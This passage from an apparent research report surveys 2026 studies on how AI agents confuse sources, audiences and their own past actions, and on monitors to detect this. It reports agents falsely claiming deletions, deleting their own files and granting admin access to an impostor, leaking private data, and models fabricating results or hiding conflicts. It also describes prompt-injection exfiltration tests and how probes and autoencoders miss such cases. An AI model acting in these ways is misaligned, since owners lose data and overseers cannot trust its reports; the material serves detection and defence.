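Wu also tested 15 models by calmly telling them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. With the original choice and the reasons for it still in the context, nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the worst model accepted it 33% of the time. Without the reasons, only four models became significantly worse, and six still caught nearly every false statement. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

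So most models that can see the record do far better than people do from memory. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and then pressed the model to change its mind, the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. If an agent changes its story when Ruth objects, that is only weak evidence that it had misremembered.

Asking a model why it chose something is different from asking what it chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who argued that people can often report the information they were thinking about without having access to the process that used it. A model has even less access to this process. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains an answer in a separate computation that starts from the answer already given and may never use whatever caused it.

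In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models explained their mistakes about writers' ages after learning the truth. They blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions, and one model often brought up stereotyping. A model could produce that perceptive-sounding admission just by reading its wrong answer and thinking of a likely fault. For the same reason, asking Claudius why it had believed it was human would have revealed very little about the cause.

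### Putting a word in a model's mouth

One experiment did find that a model can consult something from before its answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

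Next, to plant an intention, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread". Subtracting the average activity for other words left a pattern that stands for bread. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity while it processed the sentence, before the planted reply, and asked the same question again. The test used 50 pairs of sentences and words.

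| Pattern added | Where | Effect in Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | The model usually calls the word an accident |
| The planted word | On the sentence, before the reply | The model says more often that it meant the word |
| Some other word | On the sentence, before the reply | A weaker effect than the planted word's |
| The planted word | On the question, after the reply | No similar effect |

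The visible text was the same in every row, so the model can't have decided only by rereading it. It must also have drawn on its activity from before the reply, which holds a prediction of what comes next. When the planting worked, the model made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one published example it gave the reason confidently, and in the "bread" example it started to give one, then dropped it as bizarre.

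The model relies on a record of what it was likely to write, not what it actually wrote, so it still can't distinguish its own output from identical text that someone else typed.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why that food was interesting. Such models largely settle on a topic before they write the first word. In some runs, the researchers started the answer themselves with "Haggis is", and the model could usually report whether someone had started its answer. They then replaced the stored activity for the request with activity from a request to describe haggis, so that the planted opening matched the apparent plan. Across five topics, this kind of swap lowered the model's probability of reporting a planted opening from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for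 four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The opposite swap could make the model disown answers it had written freely, on all eight topics tested.

The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the plan with the text only when it has to give a verdict, so an agent may never make the comparison during ordinary work.

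Tests of newer models support this. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' own turns that argued against the models' usual preferences, such as text favoring blockbuster games over indie games. When asked whether anyone had inserted text, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of the text inserted into its reasoning. But when models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned that a turn was not theirs.

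Some models were also more likely to say they had done a task if it had succeeded. Wang and colleagues found this pattern, notably in Gemini models and GPT-5.2, when they showed models records of coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing almost all of the tasks, including most of those it had completed successfully. When an agent says whether it did something, it is therefore partly judging whether that is the sort of thing it would do.

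### Noticing a change without knowing what it was

In another, better-known test, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The model detected that something was unusual, then filled in the content with a common, concrete word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. Injection could also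 produce false claims about a body. At one setting, Qwen answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no effect in the other model that Lederman and Mahowald tested, but it used only two concepts. Success varies greatly from concept to concept, so two are too few to overturn their result.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more serious objection. The researchers added trials in which they left the model's activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Models that had passed the original test often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. Even when "someone manipulated the prompt" was one of the possible answers, the models could not reliably tell prompt manipulation from injected thoughts. They may have been detecting only that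 something was odd.

This objection has less force against the planted-word test. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word is also odd, but it did less to make the model accept "bread" than the matching pattern did. However, the test concerns one word in the previous reply, and Lindsey suspects that such abilities depend on several narrow mechanisms. The ability to check a word against a prediction would not have helped Claudius determine whether it had met the security team.

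### Whether the agent had anything to hide

Suppose Tansy tells Ruth that it has cancelled the order with Holt, but the cancellation never went through. Whether this is a lie depends first on whether Tansy had access to the truth.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), experimenters told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Every run had the same text at that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the model could not have made a different choice in each run. Yet when asked later, it gave answers spread across all ten options. These would look like changes of mind or lies to someone who assumed the model had chosen at the start. When the text did contain a choice, marked as secret, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. In a related test, two models recovered the secret in all 160 cases.

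In Tansy's case, the first step is to read the exact text the model had when it wrote to Ruth. If compaction had removed the failed cancellation, Tansy could not have been hiding it, although it still claimed more than it knew. If the error message was still there, someone could test whether the model could use it by giving the model the same context with a neutral request, such as to list every message to Holt and the result of each.

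Another test would vary what Tansy stands to gain. If Ruth had written that she would replace Tansy unless it cancelled the order, researchers could run the copies with and without that threat. A false report that appeared only under the threat would suggest deception, while one that appeared just as often without it would suggest confabulation. The result still would not be conclusive, because the models that claimed successful work as their own also made flattering errors, with no sign of a plan to deceive. *What Would Falsify It?* argues that a transcript can't show whether a cause the model never mentions affected its behavior, so the final evidence would have to come from inside the model.

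*Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the definition of confabulation should not require the account to be false, because the same process can produce a true story by luck. If Tansy did cancel the order but its context no longer shows this, "I cancelled it" is a correct guess. Counting only false reports therefore underestimates how often an agent makes things up.

### How far the comparison with people goes

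People and models both fill gaps with plausible, fluent material, though a gap alone is not enough to make either do so. In Wu's experiment, justifications for swapped choices were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so a reader could not have identified them by their polish. Fluency is an even weaker clue in an agent's report, since a model can write smoothly about almost anything.

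Models are a weaker match for people who confabulate when it comes to lacking any sense of error. Such people feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. Claudius also resisted at first, and in Ranjan and colleagues' delayed tests, models were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong about a word's source. But the models in Wu's experiment usually backed down when pressed, even about choices they could recall correctly. Whether a model resists correction may depend mostly on how the other person phrases the objection.

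The model also had nothing like a brain injury, since the same Claude ran the shop before and after the episode. Healthy people who explain choices they never made are therefore a closer comparison than Schnider's patients. But healthy people rarely report meeting a colleague who doesn't exist, so this comparison fits Claudius's excuses better than its invention of Sarah.

Training can also make a model more or less likely to invent an event. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that an untuned version of Google's Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another open model, training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced such false alarms to nearly zero, while training that only imitated good answers did not. In Lindsey's tests, however, some of the Claude versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing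 requests gave many false alarms. Training a model to always give an answer may teach it to invent one, but developers can also train it to say that nothing happened.

The most useful difference is that a harness can keep every message an agent sends or receives, whereas Henry can't replay his wedding. The agent's own notes are no substitute, because Claudius's notes included a meeting with security that never happened. If the harness had later loaded those notes into a fresh context, the model could have repeated the meeting as fact without inventing anything. A log that only the harness can write to avoids this problem, and searching it for messages from Sarah would have found none.

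## Why agents lose track of their audience

An agent may be wrong about its audience because it lost the information about who was reading, or because its context never contained it. The model often can't tell from its context who received a message, as when Tansy's reply to the timer goes to Mr Petrie's chat, but a harness's log can record this. An agent may also know exactly who is reading and still tell them something it shouldn't, which is bad judgment rather than audience confusion.

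### One tag for several people

Most chat formats assume one person talking to one assistant. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace this to training, where example conversations usually have a single user. When several people share an agent, the software typically puts all their messages under the user tag and writes each sender's name into the text. A format could give each person a separate tag, but none of the interfaces tested in the paper did.

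Suppose Ruth has told Tansy in a private chat that she would pay Holt up to £280. Ruth keeps that chat and also opens a group chat with Tansy, Holt and Mr Petrie.

| What reaches the model under the user tag | Who will read the reply |
|---|---|
| "Ruth: What's the most we can pay Holt?" (private chat) | Ruth |
| "Ruth: Remind me what we agreed?" (group chat) | Ruth, Holt and Mr Petrie |
| "Holt: What's the most you can pay?" (group chat) | Ruth, Holt and Mr Petrie |
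| An automatic message about open jobs | Nobody, Ruth or the group, depending on a setting |

"£280" is a helpful answer to Ruth in private but a harmful one in the group, even when Ruth is the person asking. The model can tell from the names in the text who is speaking, but not who else is listening. Unless the harness adds that information, the right-hand column is missing from the context.

Models seem to read speakers' names fairly well. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, marking speakers with "says", a colon, or XML tags, and the format made little difference to how well the models guarded confidential information. All three formats used a single user role, so the test can't show whether separate roles would help.

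Keeping track of several people is harder for an agent than reading their names. When Yang and colleagues replaced the participants in a meeting-planning task with one organizer who knew everyone's calendar, four models found a valid time 15 to 32 percentage points more often, although the constraints were the same. Some of that gain may come from removing the simulated participants, because a weaker simulator also lowered success.

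### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides the most detailed cases from a live system. In February 2026, the team ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, files and virtual machines, and they talked to their owners, other people and each other on Discord. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The team let untrusted people message the agents directly, which OpenClaw advises against. The team did not estimate how common the failures are.

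In at least two cases, an agent was wrong about its audience. Shapira asked Ash, an agent that belonged to Wendler, to keep a fictional password secret. Ash wrote in a public Discord channel that it would "reply silently via email only", which revealed that there was a secret. The remark makes sense only if Ash thought it was private. If a harness posts whatever the model writes between its tool calls, a note about what to do next becomes a public message.

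In the other case, a researcher impersonated Wendler by changing their Discord display name to "Chris", Wendler's first name. In the channel where Ash had already refused this person's requests, it noticed that the account's user ID was the same and refused again. In a new private channel, Ash couldn't see the earlier exchange and treated the researcher as Wendler. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files on request and gave the researcher administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions, which would help on Discord but not on every platform.

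Other agents knew who they were talking to but misjudged what that person was allowed to see. A researcher called Aditya complained to Ash about lost emails and said time was running out. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the text of nine. Ash had greeted him by his username and listed his emails separately from other people's, so it had not mistaken him for Wendler.

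Jarvis, another agent, refused when a non-owner asked for the social security number contained in an email. When the person asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number, a bank account and medical details. The refusal suggests that Jarvis could recognize the number as off limits to this person, but it didn't apply the same judgment to the whole email.

A fifth incident started as source confusion, though it looks like audience confusion. Flux saw its own Discord posts labelled with its user ID and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code in the channel to compare with the supposed copy, and realized its mistake after about six minutes.

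Some agents also reported success when they had failed. After Ash revealed the secret's existence, Shapira pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for this, so it reset its local email program and reported the secret deleted. Wendler could still see the email in the online mailbox, and Ash had lost its own access to mail. On another occasion, a researcher demanded that Ash erase all record of them. Ash removed the researcher's name from its files and wrote that the record was gone, although the conversation was still in its context. False reports like these make a leak harder to contain because the owner may think someone has already dealt with it.

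### Four models on the radio

A radio station has a large audience that the presenter can't see. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending tests, had four models run stations for six months. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Grok could not separate its internal reasoning from its public output. This would be audience confusion on a large scale, since Grok would have been broadcasting notes meant for itself.

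The examples don't quite establish that Grok's private reasoning leaked onto the air. Grok broadcast LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". Both were unfit for radio, since LaTeX is meant for a screen and "post" may have been a stray command, but neither is recognizably private reasoning. Showing a leak would require comparing what the model wrote as reasoning with what went on air.

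Grok also repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days, about 40,000 times. That looks more like self-conditioning than a mistake about who was listening. After a switch to Grok 4.3 in May, only about 3% of its 5,404 messages contained speech. The new model may have been better at keeping its work off the air, or it may just have said little.

### Remembering whom one told

People often forget who their audience was. In 2009, the psychologists Nigel Gopie and Colin MacLeod compared source memory with *destination memory*, the ability to remember whom one told something. Some students told facts to pictures of celebrities, while others read each fact silently and then saw a celebrity's face. When tested on which face went with which fact, the students who had told the facts did 16% worse, according to Memory Key's *Destination memory*.

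Gopie and MacLeod argue that telling someone a fact draws the speaker's attention to themselves and to the act of speaking, which leaves less attention for the listener. *You told me that already* (2009) reports two further experiments that support this explanation. Students did even worse when the facts were about themselves and used "I" and "my", but they did better when they said the celebrity's name before telling the fact.

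A model's history can lack a record of whom it was addressing, much as a person who is thinking about themselves can forget their listener. Ruth's message may arrive with her name on it, while Tansy's reply goes into the history with no recipient. On Wednesday, Tansy could reread every word it wrote and still not know whether Mr Petrie had seen it. Adding the recipient's name to each reply might therefore help a model too, in its case by letting it look the name up. The harness should supply the name, since Tansy's own guess may be wrong.

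### Tests of who may know what

Most laboratory tests state the recipients in the prompt, so they mainly measure whether a model acts on that information. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) gave models 562 simulated workplace chats. The model spoke for one member of a team of 20 and had notes on private facts about that person, such as an illness. Each chat ended with an ordinary question, such as whether the person could work extra hours. A good answer would decline the hours without mentioning the illness.

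In one comparison, the models received the same chats but were told either that one person would see the reply or that the whole group would. In both versions, a note warned them not to reveal the secret to those recipients. The table shows how often they revealed it anyway.

| Model | One person reads the reply | The group reads the reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
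| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

Most models did worse with the larger audience, where a leak does more harm. But the warning in the group version listed the people who should not learn the secret, and this more complicated instruction may explain part of the difference.

To find out why models leaked secrets, Ruzzetti and colleagues asked them four increasingly difficult questions about each of 200 chats: who was present, who already knew the secret, whether a particular person should hear it, and whether the whole group should. They attributed each leak to the easiest question the model got wrong. The Llama models usually failed to identify who was present. In most leaks by GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the model either got the question about the whole group wrong or answered all four correctly.

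A wrong answer about a chat doesn't prove that the same error caused the leak. A right answer is also ambiguous, because the question draws the model's attention to its audience, which it may not have considered when it wrote the reply. In a version without the warning note, instructions to reason through privacy step by step reduced GPT-5.5's leaks from 49.0% to 12.9%, which suggests that it could often use the information when prompted. The instructions also lowered its share of useful answers from 82.0% to 71.9%, so some of the improvement may come from caution alone.

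*MPCI-Bench* (2026) similarly found that models could often recognize that sharing an image would be wrong, but still leaked images when they acted through tools. Even GPT-5 did so in 56.9% of the cases where it should have withheld them.

A model can respond to a description of its recipient by becoming less careful with personal data. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared prompts that described the recipient as a human with prompts that described it as an AI agent. Across 3,464 interactions, models disclosed personal data up to 23 percentage points more often when the prompt described the recipient as an AI agent.

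In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) looked for information about the recipient in the internal activity of four small models. Their classifiers could tell five kinds of recipient apart almost perfectly. However, the prompts named the recipient, so the classifiers may have detected little more than the name itself.

Their intervention is stronger evidence. Llama 3.1 8B leaked private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays, half of which called for sharing. The researchers then shifted its activity along three directions at once, representing the type of information, the recipient, and the terms on which someone had shared it, and the leak rate fell to 5%. Shifting a single direction made leaks more common, so adjusting the model's representation of the recipient alone doesn't prevent them.

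### Lost, or never there

Models get worse at withholding confidential information as a conversation continues, which is the best evidence that they know their audience at first and then lose track of it. In Yang and colleagues' access tests, one person might be allowed to see salary data while another was not. Claude Sonnet 5's score for withholding such data from people not allowed to see it fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds.

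But a model that was confusing authorized and unauthorized users should also start refusing authorized ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Yang and colleagues examined more closely, instead became more forthcoming with everyone. Between its first and last replies, its privacy score fell from 98.6 to 77.8, while its score for helping authorized users rose from 94.7 to 96.7. This looks more like giving in to repeated requests than forgetting who was who.

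The presence of other people affected the two models differently. Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20.2 points when others were present and by 6.6 points when it was alone with the person trying to get the data. GPT-5.2's score did not fall when others were present, but fell by 28.2 points when it was alone with that person.

Missing information in the context better explains agents' actual mistakes about their audience. Ash rejected the impostor where it could see the earlier exchange, but accepted the same person where it couldn't. The "Paul" agent denied having access to Discord only after its harness had stopped sending part of its prompt. Ash's "silent" reply is a less certain example, because Ash's context may have contained clues that the channel was public. Most laboratory leaks by frontier models are a different problem, since those models usually had the information but failed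 to act on it.

These are only a few incidents, but researchers could test the explanation on a running agent. Just before each message is sent, they could ask a temporary copy of the agent who will read the message, then compare the answer with the harness's delivery record. If Tansy is wrong from the first message, it probably never had the information. If it is right on Monday but wrong about the same chat on Wednesday, it has lost track. If it correctly names Holt as the reader and then tells him Ruth's limit, the problem is judgment.

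A better model can't recover information that its context never held, but the harness often has it. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes labelling every stored fact with the people who were present when the agent learned it. The harness then adds a fact to the context only if:

people who will read the reply ⊆ people who were present when the agent learned the fact

The symbol ⊆ means that everyone on the left is also on the right. Only Ruth was present when she gave her £280 limit, so Tansy would see the limit in Ruth's private chat but not in the group chat. A delivery date agreed in the group would be available in both. If the harness can't determine who is reading, it supplies only public facts.

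In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. The rule guarantees this as long as the harness identifies the readers correctly, so the result mainly confirms that the software follows the rule. The rule controls only what the agent can see, not where the agent sends it. While talking to Ruth, Tansy could still email her limit to Holt. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes failures of this kind, in which agents posted requests to the wrong partner's channel or copied customers' phone numbers into messages for outside companies.

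## Warning signs inside the model

By the time a log shows that Tansy overspent, the order has already gone to Holt. To stop the order, the shop would need to detect the confusion earlier, while the model is still reading its record or deciding what to do. Researchers have proposed several warning signs, most of which require access to the model's internal activity.

### When the tag and the probe disagree

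The harness knows which role tag it put on each passage, and a role probe estimates which role the model has taken it for. Ye and colleagues suggest that a disagreement between the two could expose planted instructions before the model writes anything. The same comparison could catch source confusion:

gap = average P(user) − average P(tagged role), over the tokens of a passage

alarm if the tag is not "user" and gap > δ

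P is the probe's probability for a token, and δ is a margin that the operator chooses.

Suppose Tansy's message to Ruth on Monday had ended with a question, and the model later treated that question as Ruth's approval. The probe readings below are invented.

| Part of Tansy's turn | Tokens | P(user) | P(assistant) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of Holt's price | 50 | 4% | 92% | −88 points |
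| "OK to go ahead with Holt at £260?" | 10 | 70% | 24% | +46 points |
| The whole turn | 60 | 15% | 81% | −66 points |

With δ at 20 points, the question on its own triggers the alarm, but the whole turn does not, because its fifty ordinary tokens outweigh the other ten. The harness should therefore score each sentence separately, so that it could hold the payment until Ruth had answered.

Some evidence suggests that a large gap matters. Ye and colleagues hid a command in a web page in 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest.

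False alarms are a serious problem for text from tools. In the four models that Ye and colleagues tested, ordinary user-like text inside tool tags had a gap of 56 to 78 points, so a chatty customer email would trigger the alarm whether or not it contained a command. The rule should work better on the agent's own turns, because the models' usual replies registered strongly as their own, but a letter that Tansy drafts in Ruth's voice could still trigger it.

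Gupta and Tembey tested a related probe score as a detector on 2,000 planted instructions and 1,000 harmless texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 on one model and 0.77 on the other, well above chance but poor for an alarm that can block payments. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's real instruction, did better on the attacks that worked, with 0.95 and 0.89. The two could be used together, the probe to indicate to whom the model attributes "go ahead" and the attention score to indicate whether those words are influencing the order.

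The rule can't catch a harness that applies the wrong tag. If a timer's message arrives under the user tag, the rule doesn't apply to it. Nobody has published a test of the rule on an agent in its third day of running, when the disputed line may be hundreds of thousands of tokens into the record.

### A threshold on a persona direction

A model's position along a persona direction might give early warning of identity confusion. Lu and colleagues found that the position during one reply correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn, so it accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

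The threshold used for activation capping would make a poor alarm. It is set at the 25th percentile of 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and others from the model playing a character, which is roughly where the average assistant reply falls. As an alarm, it would flag roughly half of all ordinary replies. That does little harm when the response is a small correction to the model's activity, but it is too many false alarms for a monitoring system.

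An alarm threshold should be based on the agent's own normal replies. Suppose a few hundred checked replies from Tansy have an average position of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the positions follow a bell curve, 1% of normal replies fall below about 1.8 (3.0 − 2.33 × 0.5), and the shop could set the alarm there.

Suppose a customer writes about her late husband's garden, and Tansy's kind reply scores 1.6. This sets off the alarm, although Tansy has not confused its role. Emotional messages move a model away from the assistant end, and Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular voice do too. The email ordering £260 of onion sets, by contrast, is dry and businesslike, and might score 3.1.

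One partial remedy is to predict the position from the latest message and subtract that prediction from the measured position. By Lu and colleagues' figures, the remainder would have only about half to two-thirds of the original spread, so an unexplained shift would stand out more. But the subtraction also hides any real confusion the message caused.

A lower limit would miss the "Paul" agent. When it lost its assigned identity and answered as Claude, it was presumably moving towards the default assistant, which would not trigger this alarm. To detect that shift, researchers would need to measure along a direction from the default assistant to the assigned role. A pirate is far from the default assistant, but a stock clerk is so close that ordinary variation might hide the shift.

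Nobody has tested such an alarm on long agent runs. The much longer sessions that Ding and colleagues studied suggest that it would often go off when nothing was wrong, because models in those sessions changed their manner without confusing their roles.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a text-only detector, had a similar problem in daily use. It compares incoming messages with example phrases that suggest drift, and notices from the harness kept triggering it because they contained technical words such as "timeout". Skipping those notices cut false alerts by an estimated 80%.

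### Disagreement between samples

A model that is making something up may make up something different each time. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a well-known test in 2024, called *semantic entropy*. The tester asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the harness asks Tansy ten times whether Ruth approved the £260. Five answers are "yes", three are that she hasn't replied, and two are that she approved only £200. The entropy is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.5 bits, which is a clear sign of trouble. If all ten answers mean "yes", the entropy is zero, even if Tansy words each one differently. Counting those ten wordings as separate answers would give 3.3 bits and a false alarm.

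But we should expect ten identical answers on Wednesday, because all ten samples start from a summary that includes "go-ahead given" and so repeat the same mistake. Farquhar and colleagues designed their test for errors that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, not for a false belief written into the context. The test would also miss the meeting with security that Claudius's notes falsely record.

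The harness could look for disagreement earlier, when the mistake entered the record. If it had Tansy write Tuesday night's summary ten times, six versions might include a go-ahead and four a request still waiting for Ruth. That split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the harness can still check the original messages at that point to see which version is right.

An agent also takes many steps, whereas most earlier methods covered a single answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the estimate should cover the whole run, which raises the question of how to combine the steps. Here are two invented runs of 100 steps, with the model's confidence at each:

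| Run | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 100 steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.98 |

The average and the product barely distinguish the runs, while the lowest value identifies the one bad step. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, found that scores based on token probabilities depended heavily on how the values were combined. They tested five models on four sets of multi-turn tasks that required tools. The best signal was often whether repeated runs of the same task took equivalent actions. Among methods that needed little computation, asking the model to assess its own run usually worked best.

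Runs are easy to repeat in a test, but in a shop Tansy can't order the onion sets ten times to check whether it would place the order every time. The harness would have to simulate the tools or compare only the next actions Tansy proposes.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence, which had already proved unreliable on the word lists, did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence in later steps. For example, an agent might always state 80% confidence but be right 90% of the time early on and 70% of the time later. It would look perfectly calibrated when averaged over equal numbers of early and late steps.

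Lin and colleagues also point out that accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to calculate the chance that the whole run succeeds. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, the run succeeds 36% of the time when errors are independent and 95% of the time when they always occur together. An agent's errors tend to be linked because each step builds on the last.

### What the reasoning reveals

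Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and any of the four kinds of confusion could show up there. If Tansy writes "Ruth approved this on Monday" before paying, a second program can check the log and stop the payment if it shows no approval. Unlike the other signals, written reasoning has already proved useful on very long runs. Andon Labs used it to identify lies during its year-long vending simulation.

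Checking a model's reasoning for warning signs can fail because the model may leave out the important part. Gupta and Tembey report that in 31% of the cases where Dong and colleagues' probe correctly detected planted instructions in Qwen3-8B, the model never discussed the risk in its reasoning.

Models are also poor at finding errors in their own text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models flagged an error about 17% of the time when it was in their own turn, but 70% of the time when the same content came under a system tag with a label marking it as memory. With a meaningless label under the same system tag, the rate was only 30%. It may therefore help to give Tansy's reasoning to a checker as someone else's notes rather than ask Tansy to reread it.

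### Translating activity into words

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, or NLAs, are meant to reveal what a model's written reasoning leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. One copy of the model receives the internal activity at a single token and writes a short description of it. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. For three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activity.

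One of their cases is close to a prior-statement error. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, which is too late for an early warning, though a harness could still hold the message back.

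The descriptions are informative but contain many invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Given only the descriptions, another model answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the descriptions' claims. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was correct that the passage was about a real name, but it included three wrong names instead of the right one.

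Some unsupported claims could still be true of the model's internal state, which nobody can check against the text. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than specific details. This makes source confusion harder to detect, because who approved an order is a specific detail. A description might be right that the model is thinking about approval but wrong that it is thinking about Ruth. The researchers give more weight to claims that recur at neighboring tokens, since true claims recur more often.

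Training does not directly reward true descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a good reconstruction proves only that a description contains enough information to identify the activity, much as a house number identifies a house without describing it. In the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy in a short final phase of training. When they rewarded it throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

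Bazzani and Mossing also ran the test most relevant to agents. They built 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken or information was missing, and kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B reliably made up a result without disclosing it. They looked for descriptions suggesting that the model internally represented the result as false, such as "mock license records". The test flagged about 1% of honest transcripts. The number of fabrications it caught varied so much between training runs that they did not use it to compare versions of the method.

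This test checks whether a model represents its own statement as made up. If Tansy mistakes "go-ahead given" for Ruth's decision, there may be no such representation to detect. The test could help distinguish lying from confusion, but it would mostly detect lying.

The amount of output required also limits the method. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a million-token record would take 500 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activity over stretches of up to 256 tokens, which at the maximum length reduces a million readings to about 4,000. For fabrications, averaging helped until the stretch became longer than the made-up passage.

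Reading a sample of tokens takes less compute but can miss things. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens per transcript in one safety test, they found signs that Claude suspected a test less often than Claude said so openly in its responses. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that 14% to 27% of positions had descriptions containing a word the model was trained to conceal. Ten random readings would find the word at least 78% of the time if positions were independent, but neighboring tokens are not. A description can also reflect hints in the surrounding text without revealing anything hidden.

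### Who can use each signal

| Signal | What it could catch | When it appears | Longest relevant test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and probe disagree | Source confusion | Once the model has read the passage | A short task with one web page | Internal activity |
| Persona direction | Some identity confusion | Sometimes one turn ahead | 15 turns | Internal activity |
| Uncertainty | Inventions that vary between samples | Before an action, if the harness pauses to check | 50 steps | Repeated sampling; token probabilities for some methods |
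| Reasoning text | Any confusion the model writes down | Usually before the action | A simulated year | The full reasoning |
| NLA descriptions | Fabrications the model represents as false | As it writes the false statement | Selected parts of agent transcripts | Internal activity and a trained NLA |

A team that pays to use a closed model over the internet can usually sample repeated answers, and can read the model's reasoning if the provider supplies it. Running an open model makes everything in the table available. Once trained, a role probe adds only a small calculation per token. The NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half to train on 16 high-end processors, not counting an initial round of training. Anthropic has released that NLA for anyone to use.

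For closed models, the provider would have to run the internal checks itself. It could return the gap between tag and probe with each reply, as it already does with the token count, without giving customers any other access to the model's activity.

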